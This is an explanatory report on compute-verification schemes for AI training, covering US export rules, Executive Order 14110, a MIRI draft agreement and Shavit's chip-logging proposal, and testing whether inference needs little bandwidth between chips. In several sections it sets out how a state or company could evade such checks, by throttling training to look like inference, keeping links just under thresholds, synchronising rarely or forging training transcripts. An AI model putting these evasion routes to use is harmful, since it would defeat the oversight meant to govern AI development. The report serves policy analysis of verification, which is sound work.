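# Early compute-verification proposals and the assumption that AI inference needs little bandwidth between chips

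## What chips send each other in training and in inference

Compute verification means checking what a company or state does in artificial intelligence by checking the chips it uses. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests. Training the most capable models occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and an inspector can count and locate chips but not software. Between 2022 and 2024, several rules and proposals tried to use this fact to restrict or monitor very large training runs while leaving inference alone.

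These rules and proposals distinguished training from inference by the data traffic between chips. They assumed that training takes many chips with fast links between them, whereas inference takes few chips and can make do with slow links. This report calls that the low-bandwidth assumption, bandwidth being the amount of data that a link can carry per second. The assumption combines three claims, and some of them can be true even if others are false.

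### Chips, nodes and pods

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes an AI chip as a collection of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to fast memory. Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA; Google builds its own, called TPUs. Memory matters here as much as arithmetic because it has to hold the model. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Google's TPU v5e has 16 GB of memory and NVIDIA's Rubin chip, according to Tom's Hardware, has 288 GB, so this model needs at least nine TPU v5e chips but fits on one Rubin.

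A replica is one complete working copy of a model, whether it sits on one chip or many. A node is one server, usually with eight AI chips. Special short-range links connect the chips within a node. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, carries 900 GB per second per chip in the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives), 1,800 in Blackwell and 3,600 in Rubin, according to NVIDIA, which counts both directions together. A slower network of cables and switches connects the nodes. For the Rubin generation, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a network speed of 1.6 terabits (200 GB) per second per chip. That is a ninth of the NVLink speed if the network figure covers one direction, or an eighteenth if it covers both.

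The fast links between chips used to end at the server. Since Blackwell, NVIDIA has also sold rack-scale systems, in which 72 chips in one rack share links as fast as those inside a single server.

Writers on verification also speak of pods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the word for a small group of chips with fast links among themselves and very slow links to everything outside. The slowness is deliberate. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains the design, it makes it difficult to combine several pods for one large training run. (Vendors use the term more loosely: NVIDIA's "POD" is a set of 40 racks with no such restriction.)

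### One training step

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. APNIC's *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "unhappy", which might become two tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on running large models. Each token's number therefore needs 17 bits, slightly more than two bytes. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could bring this below one bit, so two bytes is a generous round figure.

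The model replaces the token's number with an activation vector, a list of 8,192 numbers that represents the token in its context. The vector passes through 80 layers in turn. Each layer multiplies it by matrices of weights and outputs a new vector of the same length. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 16 kilobytes (KB), about 8,000 times as much as the token's number. Sending a token into a model therefore takes far less bandwidth than sending its vector from one part of the model to another.

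A training step begins with a forward pass, in which a batch of text runs through the layers and the model predicts each next token. The software then measures the error and works backwards through the layers (the backward pass), computing for every weight the small correction that would have reduced the error. The full set of corrections is the gradient. It has one number for each weight, so it is as large as the model and takes up another 140 GB.

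A single replica would take far too long to process the trillions of tokens in a modern training set, so developers run many replicas at once, each on different text. This is called data parallelism. The replicas must stay identical, so they have to combine their gradients before any of them updates its weights. This exchange happens after each batch, as *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) describes. In Scher and Thiergart's baseline, a central server collects the gradients from all replicas and returns the average, so each replica sends 140 GB and receives 140 GB at every step. Real clusters usually pass the gradients around a ring instead, which doesn't reduce the volume per replica.

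The required link speed depends on how long a training step lasts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, call ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude. With ten-second steps, our 70-billion-weight replica sends an average of 14 GB per second, and receives the same amount, throughout the run.

### Splitting a replica

Replicas exchange gradients with each other. When a replica is too large or too slow to run on one chip, engineers split it across several, and those chips must also exchange data. The amount depends on how the engineers divide the model.

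Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result, and the chips then add these results together and share the sum, which is called an all-reduce. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* ranks this as the method with the most frequent communication, so developers confine it to links like NVLink. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, so one chip might hold the first ten layers and pass its vectors to the chip with the next ten, which produces much less traffic. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reported a comparison in which tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers gave the best results.

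The remaining method, expert parallelism, applies only to sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. Llama 3 70B is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its weights. Each layer of a sparse model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so the token's vector has to travel to the chips with the selected experts, and their results have to travel back and merge before the next layer can begin. If a sparse model had vectors as long as Llama's and sent each token to eight experts on eight other chips, every layer would move sixteen vectors per token, about 260 KB.

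Training runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's example is the run for Falcon-180B, which used 4,096 chips. The run used 64 replicas of the model, each spread over 64 chips in eight pipeline stages of eight chips each.

Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, worked out how much of this traffic remains when the model is only answering requests. In a dense model under tensor parallelism, every layer needs two all-reduces and the input stage needs one more. For a model with L layers and vectors of h numbers at b bytes each, spread over t chips, the volume per token is

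(2L + 1) × h × b × 2(t − 1)/t

where the last factor accounts for the way an all-reduce passes data round. (A further term, for assembling the final prediction, is small.) They checked the formula against measured traffic from Llama models of 3 to 13 billion weights, one request at a time, and the counts and message sizes agreed.

Running Llama 3 70B on eight chips with tensor parallelism takes 161 all-reduces and about 4.6 megabytes (MB) of traffic per token. Pipeline parallelism over the same eight chips needs about a twentieth as much. Xu and colleagues count two vectors at each hand-off between stages, so 32 KB per token crosses each of the seven boundaries. The total is 230 KB, which is still far larger than a two-byte token.

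### One request

Inference has no backward pass or gradients, and it doesn't need the extra state that training keeps in memory. For a 13-billion-weight model, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* estimates that inference needs 26 GB for weights, while training needs roughly 40 GB for weights, 100 GB for optimizer state (running averages used to correct the weights) and 2.5 terabytes (TB) for stored activations.

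The model processes a request in two phases. During prefill, it runs all the prompt's tokens through its layers together. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, taking each new token as input for the next. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the software stores two intermediate results per token and layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Prefill fills the cache, and decode reads it and adds to it. In Llama 3 70B, each token's entry takes up about 330 KB at 16-bit precision.

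Very little of this is visible from outside the replica. A 1,000-token prompt goes in as 2 KB, and a 1,000-token answer comes out as 2 KB. A training replica of the same model sends 140 GB of gradients at each step, 70 million times the size of that answer.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to the assumption, because a busy replica serves many people at once. Comparing rates is fairer. Suppose the replica handles 240 requests together, about the number at which How To Scale Your Model finds that a Google chip's arithmetic units are fully used, and produces one token for each request every 20 milliseconds. It then emits 12,000 tokens, or 24 KB, per second. Training needed 14 GB per second, nearly 600,000 times as much, so the gap is smaller but still enormous.

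| What crosses a link | Between which chips | Size (Llama 3 70B, 16 bits) | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | User and replica | About 2 bytes | Once per token, in or out |
| Activation vector, pipeline parallelism | Neighbouring stages of one replica | 32 KB (two vectors) | Each token, at each boundary |
| Partial results, tensor parallelism | All eight chips of one replica | About 4.6 MB | Each token, in 161 rounds |
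| KV cache of a 1,000-token prompt | Prefill chips and decode chips, where these are separate | About 330 MB | Once per request |
| Gradient | Training replicas | 140 GB each way | Every training step |

The table includes the KV cache because prefill and decode make different demands on a chip, and operators can run each phase on its own group of chips. The cache must then move from the prefill group to the decode group. In the example above, with twelve answers finishing every second, this would take about 4 GB per second, which is fairly close to the gradient traffic. Each group holds a full set of weights, so this strictly counts as traffic between replicas.

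### Three claims in one assumption

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed plan for monitoring training runs, states the assumption briefly. Shavit writes that a dangerous model, once trained, can run on consumer hardware because inference "requires far lower inter-chip communication bandwidth". This could mean that a replica of the model fits on few chips, that the chips inside a replica exchange little data, or that separate replicas exchange little data.

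The number of chips in a replica depends on how much memory it needs. Scher and Thiergart put the requirement at around ten chips for some of the best models of 2024, and noted that Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits did not fit on a server with eight H100s. The memory must hold the KV caches as well as the weights. How To Scale Your Model considers 240 simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each on the 70-billion-weight model, with everything at 8 bits. The weights take 70 GB and the KV caches take 1.3 TB. The weights alone would fit on five TPU v5e chips, but the weights and caches together need 86, or five chips with Rubin's 288 GB. Whether a few chips are enough therefore depends on the length of the conversations and the hardware generation as well as the model, and an operator who wants efficient service will often choose more chips than the minimum.

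The assumption is weakest for traffic inside a replica, even for a dense model of modest size. The same 1,000-token prompt and 1,000-token answer that cross the replica's edge as 4 KB produce more than 9 GB of tensor-parallel traffic inside it. When the replica serves 240 requests at once and generates a token for each every 20 milliseconds, each chip sends about 55 GB per second. This would exceed the capacity of a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, a common speed between servers, but would use only an eighth of what Hopper's NVLink can carry one way. Xu and colleagues argue that communication takes up a larger share of the running time in inference than in training, because decode has little computation to overlap with it. In fast inference, each message's latency also adds more time than its size does, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, and this latency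 recurs in each of the 161 rounds per token.

This internal traffic also helps to explain why replicas of dense models stayed small. How To Scale Your Model estimates that splitting Llama 3 70B across more than about 16 TPU v5e chips brings no further gain, because the chips then spend their time waiting for data from each other. The usual limit is between 8 and 32 chips. A small replica is therefore not evidence of little traffic between its chips. Real services have since spread large sparse models over many more chips.

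The assumption is best supported for traffic between replicas. Training replicas must agree on every update, while serving replicas can answer different users without exchanging any data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state the assumption in terms of this traffic, and they grant that the dozens or low hundreds of chips inside one replica communicate heavily in both training and inference. Using separate chips for prefill and decode is an exception, but operators choose this setup for efficiency and could do without it. A more serious weakness is that the assumption compares inference with training, and methods that let training replicas exchange gradients only once in several hundred steps narrow the gap without any change in inference.

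### Why link speed appeals to a verifier

Shavit calls the party that must show its compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Forbidden work is hard for the verifier to distinguish from permitted work, because two training runs with opposite purposes can use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. The code and data are also what the prover least wants to show, especially to a rival government.

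Cruder signs, such as how hard the chips are working, can be observed from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would reliably expose a state determined to cheat. If training keeps chips 40% busy and inference 20% (their illustrative figures), a state could disguise its training by slowing it to the inference level, which would make it take twice as long. The state might accept that delay for a project of national importance.

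Links offer a much wider margin. An inspector can look at cables and switches, leave cameras behind, and confirm how much data could pass between two groups of chips without learning the algorithms, the weights or the training data. The traffic can stay encrypted, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, because only its amount matters. A slow link also provides some enforcement by itself. A link that carries 1 MB per second has ample room for the 24 KB per second of answers in the example, but a replica sending its 140 GB of gradients through it would need 39 hours for a step that otherwise takes ten seconds.

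These results depend on where the slow link runs. If the pod is too small to hold a whole replica, the replica's internal traffic has to cross the link, which slows inference as well as training. At 1 MB per second, tensor parallelism would then allow one token every few seconds, and pipeline parallelism would allow about thirty tokens per second in total for all 240 users.

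## Link-speed thresholds in US rules and a draft agreement, 2022–2025

A slow link hinders training only if it connects the right chips, and the legal texts that used link speed measured different links. The first US rule covered all the links of a single chip, a later executive order covered the network of a whole data centre, and a draft international agreement covers the connection between servers. Most of these texts used link speed to help determine who needed a licence or had to report, and did not require anyone to slow a link down.

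| Text | Link measured | Speed | Computing threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, October 2022 | All links of one chip, except those to memory | 600 GB per second, both directions together | About 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, per chip | Licence for export to China |
| US request for comments, October 2023 | From a set of up to 256 chips to anything outside | 1 GB per second, in at least one direction | None given | Possible exemption from the export controls |
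| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Network within one data centre | 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) per second | 10^20 operations per second | Report to the government |
| US reporting proposal, September 2024 | Network between the machines of a cluster | 300 gigabits (37.5 GB) per second | 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly reports |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Between servers | 25 gigabits (3.1 GB) per second | 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | International monitoring |

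### The export rule and the chips made to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its rule covered chips that met two conditions at once:

- The chip could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, adding up all inputs and outputs in both directions. Traffic with the chip's own working memory did not count.
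- The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, came to at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches this figure.

The link condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid the condition by limiting the speed in software if a buyer might undo the limit. For both figures, exporters had to use the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. BIS would review most licence applications with a presumption of refusal.

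BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of citizens as reasons for the rule. Its explanation mentions AI applications and supercomputers, but neither the explanation nor the definition of the controlled chips distinguishes training from inference. BIS did not say in the explanation why it chose 600 GB per second.

The 600 GB per second threshold matched the NVLink speed of NVIDIA's A100. The newer H100 reached 900 GB per second. NVIDIA responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, which kept the AI arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had NVLink speeds of only 400 GB per second. Because the rule covered only chips that met both the arithmetic-speed and link-speed thresholds, the slower links alone took these chips outside it.

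The cut did little to separate training from inference. An H800 can send 200 GB per second each way over NVLink, while the busy eight-chip replica of Llama 3 70B in the previous section needed about 55. NVIDIA did not have to slow the network between servers, which carries the gradients. The H800's connection to the rest of its server adds about 128 GB per second to NVLink's 400 in both directions, and the total of about 530 is under the rule's threshold. The rule therefore slowed traffic inside a replica but not between replicas, where training and inference differ most. The Chinese company DeepSeek later served a large sparse model on H800s.

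A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap. BIS had learned that some chips outside the rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule defined controlled chips by total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is essentially the old product of speed and bits, with clearer instructions for calculating it, and performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links. This covered both the A800 (about 5,000) and the H800 (about 15,800). Chips with less computing power also fell under the rule if their performance density was high enough.

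BIS added performance density to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as removing "interconnect bandwidth" and adding performance density. When a company asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter", but the new criteria later in the same document contain only the two measures of computing power.

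Training is much more prominent in the 2023 rule than in the 2022 rule. BIS wrote that it had revised the criteria to ensure control of chips for AI training, and that a well-resourced buyer could still use a lower tier of chips to train large systems. It also mentioned China's "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment includes inference. But the criteria apply to a chip regardless of what its owner runs on it. The Blackwell and Rubin chips in current serving clusters exceed the computing threshold in both versions of the rule, and their NVLink speeds are three and six times the 2022 limit, respectively.

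### A request for chips that cannot be combined

The 2023 rule also brought link speed back in a different role. BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop restricted chips from working together in large numbers to train what it called large dual-use AI foundation models (general models with potentially dangerous capabilities). It could then exempt products with such a safeguard from the controls.

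In an example BIS gave, a manufacturer would sell a fixed set of chips, with up to 256 AI accelerators joined by fast links, and limit communication with anything outside the set to 1 GB per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others by signing with a private key stored in tamper-proof hardware. BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, time to market and demand. Researchers at RAND answered in 2024 with a proposal called the Fixed Set.

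By the previous section's figures, a training replica of Llama 3 70B has to send and receive 140 GB of gradients at each step, so a limit of 1 GB per second would stretch a ten-second step to at least 140 seconds. Limiting one direction is enough, because the replica needs both. For inference, 256 chips could hold 32 eight-chip replicas. If each replica sends users 24 KB of answers per second, together they use less than a thousandth of the permitted bandwidth.

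The request does not mention that advantage, though. BIS wanted to preserve "AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale", and the passage does not mention inference. The example would leave considerable room for training. A set of 256 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 10^17 operations per second, or about 10^24 in four months. It would need about 31 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for large models in the executive order that followed.

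This is also the only one of the US texts in which link speed would act as a physical barrier. A serving replica spread over up to 256 chips could run at full speed inside the set, but one that needed more chips would have to send its internal traffic through the slow link.

### The executive order's definition of a cluster

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five days after the revised export rule appeared. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any "potential large-scale computing cluster" they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

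The Secretary of Commerce was to define such clusters in detail. Until then, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". Because the connection is transitive, two machines belong to the same cluster even if data can pass between them only through other machines.

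The same section set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training most models. It gives no reason for this figure or for the cluster capacity threshold, but a cluster with exactly the threshold capacity, running at 40% of its maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order also used the cluster definition in a separate rule, under which cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Under the interim test, a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of this kind.

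The section does not mention inference. The words "for training AI" describe the capacity to be measured, not how the owner uses it, so a company that bought enough chips to cross the threshold would have had to report them even if it only served users and never trained a model.

At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s. These could hold more than 12,000 eight-chip replicas of Llama 3 70B. Replicas joined by the data-centre network would count as one cluster, even if they never exchanged data. A single replica on 72 H100s would have less than a thousandth of the required capacity. Whether the order covered a serving cluster therefore depended on the size of the site and very little on how the operator divided the model among chips.

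Newer hardware makes the capacity threshold easier to reach. The order did not specify the precision of the operations, and chips perform many more per second at lower precision. NVIDIA's 40-rack Vera Rubin POD is rated at 60 exaflops, or 6 × 10^19 operations per second, at low precision. If that rating counted, two PODs in one data centre would exceed the threshold. Even 400-gigabit links between servers are four times as fast as the order required, so the link condition would exclude hardly any modern AI data centre, whether used for training or inference.

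### The reporting proposal and the end of the order

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed permanent reporting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that BIS kept the order's threshold for models but raised the networking figure for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the computing threshold as 10^20 operations per second, the same as in the order. Companies above the thresholds would have notified BIS every quarter of their plans for the following six months, and BIS would then have sent them questions.

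*Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirements for Certain Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (Ward, Townsend and Lo, 2024) described the proposal as covering clusters "used to train such AI models". That conveys the proposal's purpose, but its thresholds measure capacity and link speed, so a site used for inference would also meet them if it had 400-gigabit links and enough chips.

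The higher figure would have exempted clusters with 200-gigabit links, a common speed in the A100 generation, from reporting. Such clusters can still train large models. If each of the eight chips in a replica has its own 200-gigabit link, the replica can send 200 GB per second, while the Llama 3 70B training run in the previous section needed an average of 14 GB per second. An owner could have avoided reporting a large training cluster by using links just below the threshold, with some loss of performance.

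BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### Sixteen chips and 25 gigabits

MIRI published a draft international agreement in 2025 with far lower thresholds. It would limit AI training worldwide and place any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. That is about one six-thousandth of the executive order's threshold.

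Link speed matters only when inspectors decide which chips belong to the same cluster. Chips form a cluster if the connection between their servers carries more than 25 gigabits per second, if they are in the same place, or if someone has networked them to run workloads together. An owner therefore cannot avoid monitoring by registering one large installation as many small ones or by installing slower cables in the same building.

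The definition makes no exception for inference and would cover almost all current serving hardware. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and one more chip would put them over it. A single server with eight Blackwell B200s exceeds it, since each B200 has more than twice the 16-bit speed of an H100. Any rack with 72 Blackwell chips also exceeds it. The speed of the outside network makes no difference for these machines.

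The draft's threshold of 25 gigabits per second would not be a safe dividing line on its own either. Sending 140 GB of gradients over such a link takes about 45 seconds, too long for a ten-second training step. But replicas that synchronise only once every 500 steps would send 140 GB every 5,000 seconds, an average of 28 MB per second, which is less than a hundredth of the link's capacity. The draft's condition on shared workloads would cover such a run, but only if inspectors found out about it.

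The draft also covers serving clusters, so it does not depend on the low-bandwidth assumption to decide which hardware to monitor. Inspectors would instead have to determine what the monitored chips are doing, and monitoring would also burden ordinary AI services.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

After the US revised its export rules in 2023, NVIDIA designed the H20 for China. The chip was poor at training but good at inference. Its total processing performance was about 2,370, which was 15% of the H100's and just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls began for chips of its density. Since the rules no longer counted link speed, NVIDIA could give the H20 the full 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth that it had cut on the H800.

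The H20 also had more and faster memory than the original H100, with 96 GB at 4 TB per second compared with 80 GB at 3.35 TB per second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, matters greatly in decode because the chips must reread the model's weights for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, eight H20s can read the 140 GB of weights in about 4.4 milliseconds, while eight H100s take 5.2. The 2022 export rule had explicitly excluded traffic between a chip and its memory from its calculation, and the 2023 revision did not add it to the criteria either.

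This advantage shrinks when a replica serves many requests together, because it reads the weights once for all of them but does the arithmetic for each. With 240 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic alone would take eight H20s about 28 milliseconds per token and eight H100s about 4, even if both ran at their theoretical maximum speeds. The H20 does best with small batches or long conversations, where the chips spend much of their time reading weights or KV caches.

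In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government would require a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In July, NVIDIA announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Opponents of the sales argued that the H20's low arithmetic speed understated its value, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer and so need much more inference. NVIDIA and its supporters replied that a ban would give the Chinese market to local competitors such as Huawei.

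The 2022 rule and its revision controlled only chips with high arithmetic speed. The licence requirement of April 2025 dropped that condition and restored link speed as a criterion, this time for a chip whose critics were mainly worried about inference.

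## Detecting training runs from chip logs and cloud records, 2023–2024

Link-speed thresholds can identify hardware suited to large training runs, but not how its owner has used it. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed determining this from logs on the chips themselves. In 2024, other researchers examined what cloud companies could infer from the usage records they already keep. Shavit's method for checking a chip works at any link speed, but his choice of which chips to check depends on link speed. The cloud studies treat network traffic as one signal among several.

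### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit assumes a prover who might gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. The prover could be a company under its own government's supervision or a state under an international agreement. The rules could limit the total computation in a training run, forbid certain training data, or cap a model's score on a test of some dangerous skill. The scheme has four parts:

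1. Each chip logs traces of its work. At random moments, its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) briefly halts the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the prover's storage. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of this snapshot, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores it where the prover cannot change it.
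2. The prover keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints of the full set of weights. For every snapshot that the verifier asks about, the prover must supply a transcript that leads to exactly those weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the prover's chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They compare serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
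4. Governments track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that the prover cannot train on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit considered this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023.

Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the original run, so Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and confirms that the result is close to the later checkpoint. The verifier cannot require an exact match, because tiny variations in the hardware make even honest repetitions diverge.

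The prover can keep its data and weights hidden from the verifier. Both sides agree on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, and the prover loads the transcript there. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes the prover submitted earlier, reruns the chosen segments, and reports only whether the prover passed.

The transcript check is the least finished part. Other researchers have found ways to fake proof-of-learning records, and a prover in Shavit's setting has two advantages over a thief who claims someone else's model: it knows the true transcript, and it may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests some safeguards, such as requiring every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator, so that the prover cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. He leaves finding a secure and efficient method to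 future research. The scheme would also miss many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023, because they lack the security features it needs.

None of these checks depends on the speed of the links between chips, so a snapshot from a forbidden run is equally strong evidence of a violation if the chip has slow links.

### Where link speed enters the scheme

Shavit's scheme covers "ML chips", which he distinguishes from consumer graphics cards by their faster communication with other chips. He compares NVIDIA's H100, at 900 GB per second, with the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 64 GB per second. He writes that the extra bandwidth is crucial for splitting training across chips, especially with tensor and data parallelism. He mentions early research suggesting that large training runs might be possible on consumer cards, though substantially more expensive and slower. If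 that became practical for rule-breakers, he would consider searching for data centres, as nuclear inspectors search for undeclared facilities, or regulating the high-capacity switches that connect the cards.

This definition leaves out personal computers but includes the data-centre chips on which companies serve their models. The two link speeds also distinguish training from inference less clearly than they seem to. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, serving takes about 55 GB per second for each chip, which would fill most of a 64 GB per second link, or exceed it if the 64 GB covers both directions. Gradient traffic in training averages less than 2 GB per second for each chip. As with the 2022 export rule, slower links on every chip mainly affect traffic inside a replica.

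Shavit's statement about inference bandwidth, quoted in the first section, comes from his discussion of the scheme's limits, where he warns that others could copy a forbidden model's weights undetectably. To support the claim that they could then run the model on consumer graphics cards, he cites *High-throughput Generative Inference of Large Language Models with a Single GPU* (2023) by Sheng and colleagues. That paper concerns inference on one GPU, with no data exchanged between GPUs, so it bears only on how little hardware one copy of a model can run on.

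Another reason he left deployment aside is that enforcing rules on every use of a model through hardware would require authorities to monitor people's personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. This objection applies at any link speed, but not to companies that serve models from large data centres.

Shavit returns to link speed in a footnote about exempting some chips from monitoring, for use in education or small-scale research, where the cost of compliance would be prohibitive. He suggests restricting which of these chips can be linked to which others, so that nobody could combine them for a large run. The US government's request for comments in October 2023 and RAND's Fixed Set later developed the same idea. The footnote relies on large training runs needing many connected chips and does not mention inference. Shavit also leaves open how an inspector could later verify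 the chips' wiring.

### Checking inference without measuring bandwidth

Shavit suggests a way to verify inference in data centres that does not involve bandwidth. In general, the logging scheme gives the verifier no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, because AI chips can also run other programs, such as climate models. In another footnote, he calls inference an especially straightforward case. The firmware could take a snapshot of the weights while the model is serving users, and the verifier could trace them to a training transcript as before.

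He gives the idea only a sentence. Its main advantage is that a verifier who had checked one transcript could use it for every replica of a model, whether the replica occupied one chip or several hundred. Serving leaves the weights unchanged, so snapshots from every replica should match parts of the same finished weights. A chip secretly training another model would hold weights that matched none of the declared ones.

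The records would need to cover more than training. Operators often compress weights to 8 bits or fewer for serving. A snapshot would then no longer match the weights that training produced, so the prover would have to document the conversion too. Shavit also requires a transcript for every model found on a sampled chip, even a small one, because the verifier cannot tell from a fragment of weights how large the training run was. A company that serves a model trained by someone else would have to get the transcript from the developer, or the verifier would need a list of known models to compare with.

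### How many chips inspectors must examine

The cost of including serving chips depends partly on how the number of inspections grows with the number of chips. Shavit calculates the number of chips, s, that inspectors must sample in each round:

s ≥ (Tm / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, H is the number of operations in the run, and a is the number of operations a chip performs per day. T is the length of the run in days, and Tm is the number of days between rounds of inspection. C is the number of chips in the prover's fleet, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.

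The expression H / (a × T) is the number of chips the run needs, so dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The last bracket is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot between two rounds. The rest of the formula gives the number of draws needed to make at least one success likely.

One row of Shavit's results covers a projected model with 280 billion weights, which he calls Chinchilla-280B. Training it would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 115,000 days on one H100 running at its full 16-bit speed, so 314 H100s could finish in a year. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run.

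| Chips in the fleet | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

The caption in Shavit's paper gives the length of the run as 30 days, but the figures correspond to a 365-day run with inspections every 30 days. In the fleet of 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part and, if it did, a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 0.30% chance of success, and 771 inspections give a 90% chance of at least one success.

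For large fleets, the verifier has to inspect about 0.77% of the chips each year, regardless of fleet size. Detecting a training run a tenth as large would require about ten times as many inspections. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped training at that point.

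The chance of detection depends mainly on total chip time, so the prover would gain little by spreading a run out differently. Using fewer chips for longer, even a hundred times longer, would lower the chance by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time would raise it. A run of 115,000 chip-days produces about 11,500 snapshots. A company could not avoid detection by training on a very large serving fleet during its quiet hours, as long as the serving chips also carried the logging firmware.

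Exempting chips used only for inference would save many inspections. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. At Google, it reports, inference accounted for 60% of the energy used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. If 90% of a fleet of 10 million chips ran only inference, and the verifier could safely ignore them, inspectors would sample the remaining million. That would take about 7,700 inspections a year instead of 77,200. With Google's 60% share, it would take about 31,000.

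The exemption is safe only if the serving chips cannot train a large model together. If each had fast links to many other serving chips, 314 of the nine million exempt H100s could complete the Chinchilla-280B run in a year without any risk of inspection. To prevent this, the verifier would have to include all the serving chips in the sample again, which would require up to ten times as many inspections.

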